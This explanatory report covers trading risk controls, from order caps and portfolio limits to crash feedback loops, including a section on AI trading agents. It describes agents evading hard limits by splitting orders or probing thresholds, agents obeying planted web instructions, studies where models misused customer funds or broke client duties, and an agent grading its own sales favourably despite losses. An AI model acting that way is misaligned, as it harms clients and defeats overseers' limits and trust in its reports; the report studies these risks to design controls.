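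Tighter limits also stop legitimate trades. Suppose a broker considers lowering its cap on single orders from £10 million to £3 million. The lower cap would block another 20 legitimate orders a day. At £400 each in delay and staff time, that would cost £2 million over 250 trading days. If a mistaken order between £3 million and £10 million costs £100,000 on average, the lower cap saves money only if it prevents more than 20 such mistakes a year. The broker would probably do better to keep the hard block at £10 million and add a soft alert at £3 million. ESMA's briefing strongly recommends setting soft alerts at lower thresholds than hard blocks.

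A fixed number of shares is also a poor measure of an order's size. Selling 400,000 shares in a supermarket is easy if five million trade each day, because the order is only 8% of daily volume. In a small company with a daily volume of 300,000 shares, the same order is 133% of it. Limits based on average daily volume account for this difference, but the average can overstate that day's volume on a bank holiday, when fewer people trade.

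Price collars are hardest to set when prices are moving fast. If a collar allows orders within 3% of yesterday's closing price of £5.00, and bad news takes the shares to £4.75, it will block every legitimate sell order at the new price. A fund that needs to reduce its risk would then be unable to sell.

Measuring from the last trade solves that problem but creates another. A faulty program could sell at 3% below the last price, then 3% below the new one, and so on. After ten such trades the price would be

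$$£5.00 \times 0.97^{10} \approx £3.69$$

which is a fall of 26%, even though every order was inside the collar. Article 15 therefore requires collars that work both on each order and over a period of time. A firm could allow 3% from the last trade and no more than 8% in five minutes, for example, though an honest seller in a real crash might then have to wait for someone to review the limit.

A reasonable change to a limit can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic shook markets, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change for two years, and on the day of the mistaken basket the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more. A temporary limit should have an expiry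 date, so that the normal limit returns unless somebody renews the change.

Who can change a limit matters as much as where it is set. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, so most were probably not attempts to take more risk. But a limit that traders can raise by themselves is closer to a soft alert, and ESMA's definition of a hard block excludes any that a trader or trading desk can override.

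ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* says that FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, wants firms to set limits that suit their business and to record changes made during the day. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers. A limit that hasn't triggered in two years may be too loose, and traders may learn to ignore one that triggers every hour.

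Blocking an order can also cause harm if the order is one half of a pair. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required matching orders to buy and sell at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's check had worked correctly, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders.

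### Small orders that add up

A program can do great damage even when each of its orders is well within the limits. The SEC, when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but in two minutes the algorithm sends 120,000 of them, worth $720 million in total.

No sensible cap on a single order would catch this. A message limit would, but a slower fault could stay below it. One $6,000 order a second over a US trading day of six and a half hours comes to $140 million. The firm also needs a limit on the total:

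$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, p_i \le V_{\max}$$

With a $10 million limit, the fast algorithm would have to stop after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds. The slow one would run for about 28 minutes before reaching the same total, giving staff time to notice. The limit has to include orders that are still waiting to trade. Otherwise the algorithm could send orders worth far more than $10 million before the first trades were completed.

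Most large orders reach the market in small pieces, so a firm can apply a limit to the total only if it tracks which pieces belong together. ESMA's briefing says that checking only the pieces, called child orders, is not enough. A firm should check the parent order before the algorithm splits it, then each child order, and then the running total. If the fund's £2 million sale goes out as 100 orders of £20,000, the check on the running total would stop a 101st.

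Citigroup had a failure of this kind a year before the mistaken basket. In January 2021 its staff asked engineers to remove some checks from its order router because another system already ran them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate child orders. In May the router began sending orders for one client's trade at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's staff stopped the router at 14:45, after it had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

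At that rate, a million orders take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the alert depended on the check that the bug had disabled. A duplicate safety check provides protection when the first one fails, so removing it is riskier than it can look.

### Limits on AI agents

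Most of these checks apply to an AI agent without change, because a £10 million order exceeds a £3 million cap whoever sends it. The broker's duties under Rule 15c3-5 also don't depend on whether a person or a program made the decision. But an agent can respond to a blocked order by looking for another way to reach its goal, which an ordinary algorithm does only if somebody programmed it to.

Suppose the fund tells an agent to raise £2 million by noon and caps each order at £500,000. The agent tries to sell all the supermarket shares at once, and the check blocks the order. The agent then sends four orders of £500,000, which is what the fund would want. But if it misreads the confirmations and concludes nothing was sold, it might turn to the bank shares and send four more. All eight orders pass the cap, but a £2 million limit on the whole task would stop the fifth order.

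Splitting an order is normal, so the fund can't simply forbid it. ESMA says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order, but an agent could do this without intending to evade the rule. It could also find the limit by trial and error, sending orders for £600,000, then £550,000, then £500,000 until one passes. The fund could suspend an agent after three blocked orders and require a person to restart it, much like the execution throttle in Article 15.

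A program separate from the model has to enforce the task limit by adding up the agent's sales and refusing any order that would exceed it. If the fund only writes "never sell more than £2 million" in the agent's instructions, it relies on the agent to remember the instruction, add up its sales correctly and ignore any planted text that contradicts it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, hard loss limits outside the model prevented a crash, which supports this approach, although simulated agents may have fewer ways to get around a limit than real ones.

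Permissions limit what the agent can do. For this task, the fund could issue a login that expires at noon and lets the agent only read prices and holdings and sell shares the fund already owns. The agent could not borrow money, sell short, open another account or change its own limits. If it followed instructions on a malicious web page to buy a worthless share, the order would fail because the login does not allow purchases.

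US and European regulators have started to apply these ideas to AI. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA tells brokers there that autonomous agents may need new forms of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. This advice doesn't show how well such restrictions work in live trading.

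ESMA's briefing focuses on firms that use AI less visibly, to generate trading signals that an ordinary algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human involvement. A firm might test the algorithm thoroughly but forget that its signals now come from a much less predictable source. ESMA therefore expects firms to set their checks for the full range of signals the algorithm might act on, whether or not the technology generating them always gives the same output for the same input.

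A firm should cap the size of an AI agent's orders according to how much the firm can afford to lose, and use the agent's past behaviour mainly to set the soft alerts. With a rule-based algorithm, staff can read the code, find the largest order it should ever send and set the cap slightly higher. But an agent whose largest order in 1,000 tests was £300,000 might still send one for £3 million.

Limits set by individual brokers also fail to cap an agent's total sales. If two brokers each allow an agent £2 million of sales, it can sell £4 million without breaking either limit, because each broker checks only the orders it receives. The fund needs to count sales across both accounts itself, at a point that every order must pass, such as the internal servers in the FCA's review. Before the first trade, it should also decide who is responsible for the limits, because someone has to approve or refuse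 the agent's requests for higher ones.

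## Oversight of a whole portfolio

A cap on orders limits how much a fund trades but not what it ends up owning, so it didn't stop the supermarket sale from leaving too much of the hypothetical fund in banks. To catch that, someone has to look at all the positions at once and estimate how they would move together.

### How acceptable trades add up

Suppose a fund holds 100 positions of $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. Each has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily return) of 2%, so it gains or loses less than $200,000 on about two days in three. Few risk officers would object to any one of these positions.

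The risk of the whole fund depends on correlation, which is zero when two positions move independently and one when they move in perfect step. If N equal positions all have volatility s and every pair has correlation c, the volatility of the portfolio is

$$\sigma_p = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)c}$$

The 1/N term comes from each position's own ups and downs, which largely cancel out in a big portfolio. The term with c comes from movements the positions share, so adding more positions can't remove it.

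Risk staff often turn volatility into value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. For a portfolio worth V, if returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the one-day 99% VaR is

$$\text{VaR}_{99\%} = 2.33 \times \sigma_p \times V$$

| Correlation between positions | Daily volatility of the fund | One-day 99% VaR |
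|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | $4.7 million |
| 0.1 | 0.66% | $15.4 million |
| 0.5 | 1.42% | $33 million |
| 1 | 2.00% | $47 million |

The same 100 positions can therefore be seven times as risky at a correlation of 0.5 as at zero. At 0.5, spreading the money over 1,000 positions would barely help, lowering VaR by less than $200,000.

An AI agent could build a risky portfolio even if no single trade looks wrong. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six language models as stock traders and found that all five that traded actively favoured stocks with the most positive news. Such an agent may have a good reason for each purchase and still end up with many stocks that depend on the same news.

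A check on single orders would probably block a $500 million sale of stock-index futures, even though the sale could make the fund safer. At a correlation of 0.5, it would cut VaR from $33 million to about $17 million if the futures matched the shares' common movement exactly.

### Limits on the whole portfolio

The simplest portfolio limits cap how much of a fund can be invested in one company, industry or country. They use only current prices and positions, so they don't depend on forecasts. But price changes can push a fund over a limit without any trading. If the hypothetical fund's £3 million of bank shares rose by 30% and its other holdings kept their value, banks would make up 35.8% of the fund, above its 35% limit. So the firm has to recalculate these percentages when prices move, as well as before each trade.

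A similar limit applies to leverage, which is assets divided by the investor's own capital. At a leverage of five, a 20% fall in the assets' value wipes out the capital.

VaR puts very different positions on one scale, but it depends on estimates. If staff measured the correlation at 0.1 in a calm year and it rose to 0.5 in a crisis, the fund's VaR would more than double without a single trade. VaR also gives no information about how large the losses beyond it might be. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss L on the days when losses reach or exceed VaR:

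$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}[L \mid L \ge \text{VaR}]$$

Suppose a strategy earns a little on most days but has a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million. Its 99% VaR is close to zero, because the large loss happens less often than one day in a hundred. Its 99% expected shortfall is about $250 million. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, chose expected shortfall over VaR for its newer market-risk rules partly for this reason.

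In a stress test, staff pick a bad event and calculate what the fund would lose, without estimating how likely the event is. If bank shares fell 40% and nothing else moved, the hypothetical $1 billion fund would lose 12% before the supermarket sale and 15% after it. Staff might also assume a correlation of 0.8 and a daily volatility of 5%, which would give the fund a VaR of $104 million. The people running the portfolio have a reason to choose mild events, so the risk function should choose the events instead.

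A drawdown stop cuts positions once the fund has fallen a set amount from its peak:

$$D_t = 1 - \frac{V_t}{\max_{u \le t} V_u}$$

Like other loss limits, a drawdown stop works even if the firm's risk models are wrong. But it acts only after the loss, and it may sell at the worst time. Wang's agents had no such stop, but their trading shows the danger of selling at a bad time. In a replay of 2020, they held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's February peak, 14% at its March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Drawdown stops can also deepen a market fall if many funds have similar ones.

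There is some evidence that fixed portfolio limits reduce losses. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* describes Steward, the investing system with the ten-minute morning sessions. Fixed code stops Steward from putting more than 20% of its money in one position, 40% in one sector or 90% in the market overall. To test Steward's rules without a language model, the researchers applied them to random stock choices from 2015 to 2026. The rules reduced the largest drawdown in all 50 versions, and the median fell from 37% to 28%. They did not lower the return per unit of risk.

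The same rules helped much less when the system bought stocks that had recently done well just before semiconductor shares fell in the summer of 2026, and the test portfolio lost 27%. Steward's live portfolio, which traded with simulated money, lost 0.3% in that period because its agents had already sold their semiconductor shares.

### Who may override a limit

Firms differ in how they arrange this. A reasonable version for the $1 billion fund, with invented limits, might be:

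| Control | Limit | How often the firm checks it | Who may allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in one industry | 35% | Before each trade and as prices move | Chief risk officer, with an expiry date |
| Leverage | 1.5 | Before each trade and as prices move | Nobody, if the law or a promise to investors sets it |
| 99% VaR | $25 million | Several times a day | Risk committee |
| 99% expected shortfall | $35 million | Every day | Risk committee |
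| Loss in the worst stress test | 15% of the fund | Every week and before large changes | Risk committee |
| Drawdown | Halve positions at 8%, sell at 12% | As prices move | Chief risk officer, not the portfolio manager |
| Model version | The approved version only | Every day | Validator and chief risk officer together |

The portfolio manager should be able to tighten any of these limits but not loosen them. Steward applies the same principle to its AI risk manager, which can reject a plan or shrink its trades but can't approve anything that the fixed rules have blocked. If it fails to respond, the system rejects the plan. The AI risk manager reviewed 90 plans, rejected four and made 146 smaller changes.

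### When human approval works

Human approval suits portfolio decisions because there are few of them and most can wait. Wang's agents, for example, decided once every five trading days. If a fund rebalances weekly with 20 trades, a reviewer can spend half an hour on the whole plan and will see about 50 plans a year. Fatigue should therefore be much less of a problem than in a fraud queue.

The reviewer needs to see the portfolio that the plan would create, because a list of orders would show the supermarket sale as one ordinary trade. With a line reading "Banks: 30% before, 37.5% after, limit 35%", the reviewer would spot the problem in seconds. The reviewer could then ask the agent to sell a fifth of every holding instead, which would raise the same £2 million and leave banks at 30%.

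This stops working if the figures are old. Suppose the $1 billion fund starts the day with $100 million in banks, and its agent moves another $50 million into them every hour. After five hours, banks make up 35% of the fund. A risk report based on last night's closing positions still shows 10%, and the staff may not learn of the breach until the next morning. The fund could pay for reports during the day or cap how much the agent may change between reports. A $100 million cap would keep the bank share on the reviewer's screen within ten percentage points of the true figure, apart from price changes.

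A wrong model is harder to deal with, because adding reviewers doesn't help when they all see the same wrong number. Staff can compare the model's predictions with actual losses. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. If the fund assumed a correlation of 0.1 and the true figure was 0.5, losses would exceed its VaR on about one day in seven, and staff would notice within weeks. But if the correlation rises only in a crisis, the model could pass this test for years and then fail in the crisis, so somebody also has to question its assumptions.

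### Model validation and the new US guidance

Model validation is a check on whether a model works and where it stops working, preferably done by people who did not build it. From 2011, the main US text on this for banks was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve supervisory letter. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

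The regulators kept the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. It examines the model's design and assumptions and compares its outputs with real outcomes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Monitoring continues after validation because market conditions may change and the model may no longer suit them.

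The guidance also covers the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. This matters for a portfolio because ten approved models can fail on the same day if they all underestimate the same correlation.

The guidance leaves two large gaps in oversight. First, it sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. Second, it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a language-model agent manages a bank's portfolio and an ordinary statistical model measures the VaR, the guidance covers the VaR model but not the agent.

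Banks still have to choose suitable controls for such agents under their general risk management. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### Two Sigma

A wrong model is especially hard to spot when someone has changed it in secret, as happened at Two Sigma, a US investment manager that uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell. The guidance for banks does not apply to Two Sigma, and the changed models were conventional forecasting models, not AI agents.

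The SEC settled charges against Two Sigma in January 2025. According to the SEC's announcement, carried in Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee was able to change, without authority, the parameters (numerical settings that shape a model's forecasts) of more than a dozen models.

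The changes led to gains for some funds and losses for others. Two Sigma repaid affected funds and accounts $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge about whistleblower protection.

In September 2025 the SEC sued the former employee, Jian Wu, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts, then told Two Sigma that their forecasts were unique. This allegedly earned Wu millions of dollars in bonuses and caused the firm to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

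The portfolio formula shows why copied forecasts are dangerous. Suppose a fund splits its money equally between 14 models and believes the correlation between their returns is 0.1. The fund's volatility should then be about 41% of a single model's. If the true correlation is 0.9, the fund's volatility is about 95% of a single model's, more than twice what its managers think. A reviewer could approve every trade without noticing the extra risk, because each trade comes from an approved model and may be within every limit.

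The SEC dates the first alleged change to November 2021, about two years and eight months after employees had recognised the weaknesses. Two Sigma therefore had plenty of time to prevent it. A basic process for changing a live model might be:

1. The developer changes a copy of the model that cannot trade.
2. A validator runs the old and new versions on the same data and compares the positions they would take.
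3. Someone whose pay does not depend on the model approves or refuses the change.
4. A separate team installs the new version. The developer has no permission to edit the live one.
5. Every day, a program compares the live settings with the approved ones and reports any difference to risk staff.

The daily comparison takes few resources and would probably have exposed an unauthorised change within a day. It would not catch a developer who misled the validator from the start, so the firm should also check whether supposedly different models are making the same forecasts.

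### Changes to an AI agent

An agent's instructions and memory affect its trades, so a firm has to control changes to them as well. In Steward's design, for example, the system proposes changes to its own instructions every quarter. Fixed code accepts or rejects each proposal, and no proposal can alter the risk limits or the AI risk manager's instructions.

The researchers tested proed changes to the instructions by running recorded inputs through the old and new versions. The first change was meant to make the system buy less on strong bad news. It had almost no effect, since position sizes changed no more than when the same instructions ran twice. The second was meant to make an agent act on opportunities it kept missing. It did so in 5 of the 20 runs where it should have, compared with none under the old instructions. Each test cost about $16 or $17, cheap enough to run before every change.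 These tests show whether a change affects decisions but not whether it improves them.

An agent should not validate its own work. One of Steward's agents graded 134 of 163 sales as correct. But a later price check in code showed that the shares agents had chosen to sell gained another $19,900 after the sales, compared with the $800 profit the system had made on them. Anyone relying on the agent's grades would have missed its biggest weakness.

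### Language models in backtests

Investment firms usually validate a strategy with a backtest, which calculates how it would have performed in the past. Language models are often trained on text about the period being tested, so their decisions in a backtest may already reflect what happened next.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the returns of five published trading agents before and after October 2023, when the training data for their underlying model, GPT-4o, ended. The tests used large US technology shares from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. FinMem, the agent with layers of memory, did worst. When the researchers altered the agents' news and price data, between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the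 agents were partly relying on memorized history.

Li and colleagues' own results don't fully support their description of the later returns as "a statistical zero". In another test, from July 2024 to June 2025, several agents beat holding the asset. One gained 27.8% trading Apple shares, while the shares themselves fell 3.4%. Memorised prices can't explain those gains, but a test of six well-known assets over one year is too small to establish skill.

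Language models do less well in longer and stricter tests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test of more than 100 stocks over 20 years in which the reported advantages of language models largely disappeared. On one benchmark in *MemTrial* (2026), every method based on a language model did worse after the training cutoff than splitting the money equally. These results are also a reason for caution about JPMorgan's favourable backtests if any of the test years came before its models' training cutoffs.

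Wang's test is the most careful of these. It shows each headline only after its publication time, hides company names in some runs and repeats the runs. Timing errors alone can create a false profit. A simple rule that traded on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, because some headlines came out after the market had closed. With correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

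Wang also separates skill from luck in the market by estimating

$$r_t = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_{k,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the portfolio's return above that of cash, the f terms are the returns of the market and of common styles such as growth stocks, and the β terms are the portfolio's exposure to each. Alpha (α) is the average return that those exposures don't explain, and ε<sub>t</sub> is the remaining daily noise. In 91 runs of six models, no run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' choices did about as well as random stocks from the same industries.

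A single run is too noisy to show moderate skill, so the average is better evidence. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a firm that picks a portfolio agent after one good backtest may be picking a lucky one. The six models were small or mid-size, and stronger models might do better.

### Trials in live markets

Live trials avoid the memory problem because their results can't be in a model's training data. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances from Alpha Arena, a 2025 tournament in which six models started with $10,000 each. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of cryptocurrency agents that their own company ran. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes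 a system with a much better return, but fixed fallback rules ran that account, so the return is not evidence of a language model's skill.

| Trial | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Real | Ended 3 November 2025 | Four of six models lost money, and the total fell by about 30% |
| DeepFund, in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* | Not stated in the survey | 24 trading days | One of nine models made money while the S&P 500 fell 6.9% |
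| Barton and colleagues, first group | Real | 21 days in early 2026 | 16% of 3,505 accounts made a profit |
| Barton and colleagues, second group | Mostly simulated | 69 days in mid-2026 | 15% of agents were ahead in the final week, against 53% of human accounts |
| Steward | Simulated | 102 trading days in 2026 | Gained 5.0%, against 12.4% for a US index fund |
| Jia and colleagues | Simulated | March to August 2026 | Gained 34.5%, against 14.4% for a US index fund |

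Most of these trials were short, and the first group in Barton and colleagues' study paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, which would ruin most active traders. Little evidence so far suggests that language models can beat the market by themselves. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) also found that models with high scores on general benchmarks did not trade better, so a firm can't assume that a strong general model will manage a portfolio well.

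How the agents handled risk matters more to an overseer than whether they made money. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions from the second group by how volatile the market had been. Median leverage, the size of a position divided by the money backing it, was five in every category, even though volatility was almost six times as high in the most volatile category as in the calmest. To keep the risk of each position the same, the agents would have had to cut leverage from five to about 0.9 in the most volatile markets. The exchange's rules forced 0.7% of positions to close in the calmest category and 4.3% in the most volatile.

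The developers tried making agents calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents that did the calculation were closed out 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, probably because the agents taking the most risk were more likely to do it. The calculation didn't make them choose smaller positions. A clear instruction can work better. When Wang added a rule to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, one model reduced its share in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. Instructions may therefore be good enough for expressing a preference, but not for setting a limit that protects the fund.

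### Duties to clients

A portfolio manager can stay within every risk limit and still breach fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the client's interest. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a 2024 Bank of Italy study by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, was an early test of whether language models respect this duty. The researchers told models to act as the chief executive of a financial firm and tested whether they would use customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. A later version covered twelve models.

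The abstract of *Chat Bankman-Fried* reports that models differed widely in how often they misused the money. Changes in risk tolerance, expected profit and regulation affected their choices in the way economic theory predicts, but changes in corporate governance did not. The models are now old, so the study is more useful as a method than as a guide to how current models behave.

Later tests suggest that the problem persists. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then gave them criminal instructions. Twelve followed the instructions at least half the time, while the other four, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, resisted. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 openly available models that negotiated for a client. The models broke at least one duty in 48% of the deals they reached, for example by revealing the client's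 limit price or agreeing without required approval. Liu tested extra safeguards on one model, and neither better instructions nor a guard written in code helped much.

None of these tests involved managing a real portfolio, but Liu's result suggests that code is better at enforcing a 35% industry limit than at enforcing a duty of loyalty, which is harder to measure. A fund can still reduce the opportunity for disloyalty by letting the agent trade within client accounts but not move money out of them.

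## How prudent decisions by many firms can add up to a crash

A fund that cuts its positions after a loss is following good practice. But its sales lower the price, which causes losses at every other fund that holds the same shares. Some of those funds may then have to sell too. In this way, a small fall in price can grow into a large one even if every fund obeys its own limits.

### One fund with a leverage target

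Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of shares, bought with $2 billion of its own capital and $8 billion of borrowed money, so its leverage is five. If the shares fall 2%, the fund loses $200 million. It now has $9.8 billion of shares and $1.8 billion of capital, so its leverage has risen to about 5.4. With $1.8 billion of capital, it can hold only $9 billion of shares at a leverage of five, so it sells $800 million of shares and repays some of its debt.

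In general, a fund with assets A and target leverage k that suffers a fall of r must sell

$$A(1-r) - k\left(\frac{A}{k} - rA\right) = (k-1)\,r\,A$$

The first term is what the shares are now worth, and the second is what the remaining capital can support. A fund that borrows nothing has leverage of one and doesn't have to sell.

If each dollar sold lowers the price by a fraction m, the sale causes a second fall of gr, where

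$$g = m(k-1)A$$

The second fall forces another sale, which causes a third fall of g²r, and so on. When g is below one, the falls add up to

$$r + gr + g^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-g}$$

Suppose selling $1 billion of these shares lowers the price by 0.1%. Then g is 0.04, and the fund's selling deepens a 2% fall to about 2.1%. Its risk staff could reasonably ignore the difference.

### Twenty funds at once

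If several identical funds hold the same shares, their values of g add together:

| Number of funds | Strength of the loop, g | Total fall after a first fall of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.3% |
| 15 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 10% |

The first fund adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the fall, while the twentieth adds 1.7. With 25 funds, g reaches one, so each round of selling causes another just as large and the sum has no limit. The selling continues until new buyers arrive or the funds run out of shares.

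The calculation assumes that the funds hold the same shares, return to their targets immediately and face a constant price impact. It also treats A as fixed. If the funds' holdings shrink after each round, as they would in practice, twenty funds turn the 2% fall into about 6.5% instead of 10%. If the funds went only halfway back to their targets in each round, g would halve to 0.4.

Price impact usually gets worse in a panic, though. If selling $1 billion moved the price by 0.15% instead of 0.1%, g for the twenty funds would be 1.2. The formula is therefore poor for forecasting, but it shows how a market can absorb many small shocks and then fail to absorb one that looks much the same.

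### What each fund can see

Each of the twenty funds can calculate its own contribution of 0.04 but not the other 0.76, because rivals keep their positions secret. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which examines AI in the financial system, gives a related reason for this kind of selling: individual institutions may not consider their collective effect on the market.

Better information would only partly solve this. Suppose one fund knew everyone's positions and decided not to sell. The total fall would be 8.3% instead of 10%, which would help the other nineteen. But the fund would have lost about $830 million of its $2 billion of capital, and its leverage would be nearly eight. Its lenders might then demand their money back, so a fund that knew the other nineteen's positions would have a strong reason to sell first.

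### Risk limits that tighten in a fall

Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand studied a similar loop in *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics* (2004). In their model, traders have a VaR limit, and the sales it forces make prices more volatile. They use the term "endogenous risk" for risk that arises from traders' reactions to one another.

With the 99% VaR formula used for portfolios, the most a fund may hold is

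$$V_{\max} = \frac{\text{VaR limit}}{2.33\,\sigma}$$

where σ is daily volatility. A fund with a limit of $233 million can hold $10 billion of shares when volatility is 1%. If volatility rises to 1.25%, it can hold only $8 billion and must sell the other $2 billion, even if it has borrowed nothing. Twenty such funds would sell $40 billion. At the price impact assumed above, this would lower the price by another 4%, which would raise measured volatility and tighten the limits again.

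The loop also runs in good times. Low volatility allows funds to buy more, which pushes prices up and enlarges the positions they will later have to sell.

Risk limits are still worth having, because a fund without one might fail, and its lenders would then sell everything it had pledged to them. A firm can make its limit steadier by measuring volatility over several years instead of several weeks, but the limit will then respond more slowly when the market does become more dangerous.

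### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that used computer models to pick US shares suffered very large losses. These funds typically bought some shares and sold others short, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would have little net effect on them. The S&P 500 index rose on 7 and 8 August, two of their worst days.

The funds didn't publish their positions, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day, the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better.

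| Date | Return of the simulated strategy, without borrowing |
|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% |
| 8 August | −2.83% |
| 9 August | −2.86% |
| 10 August | +5.92% |

The three losses add up to 6.85%. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for each dollar of capital would have lost about 27%, and one that cut its positions on Thursday would have missed much of Friday's rebound.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments elsewhere. The sales hurt funds with similar portfolios, and those funds cut their own positions to reduce risk. The rebound supports this account, since bad news about the companies would probably have lowered their share prices for longer.

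The strategy's average daily return in the simulation also fell, from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which gave funds a reason to borrow more to keep their returns up. So the funds had probably become more crowded and more leveraged, and both changes raise g.

In a later paper, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data* (2011), Khandani and Lo found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found signs that market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and sell, began to pull back on 8 August. That would have made each sale move prices more, just as the funds were selling most.

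This evidence is indirect, because it comes from simulated portfolios and not from the funds' own records. But the pattern is hard to explain unless many funds held similar positions. These firms had mostly written their own software and guarded it closely, so they didn't need a shared supplier to end up in the same trades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash was much faster. US share prices had already been falling that day amid worries about Greek government debt. In the afternoon they fell several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

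The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to hedge shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which people and several algorithms considered price and time as well as volume, took more than five hours.

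High-frequency traders, who trade rapidly and hold positions only briefly, were among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began to sell what they had bought, and much of the trading was these firms passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. The selling program measured volume, so this back-and-forth trading could make the market appear able to absorb more sales.

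That creates another loop. Suppose each contract the program sells adds six to the volume, one for the original sale and five for resales. A target of 9% then gives the loop a strength of 0.09 × 6, or 0.54. The program would eventually sell about 2.2 times as fast as it would if its own sales and the resales didn't count toward the volume.

The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27. The bids left in its order book dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

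Trading in individual shares broke down as well. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check the data and the firm's exposure to risk. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but because many did it at once, many bids disappeared together. In some shares the only bids left were placeholder quotes at a penny, which nobody had expected to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

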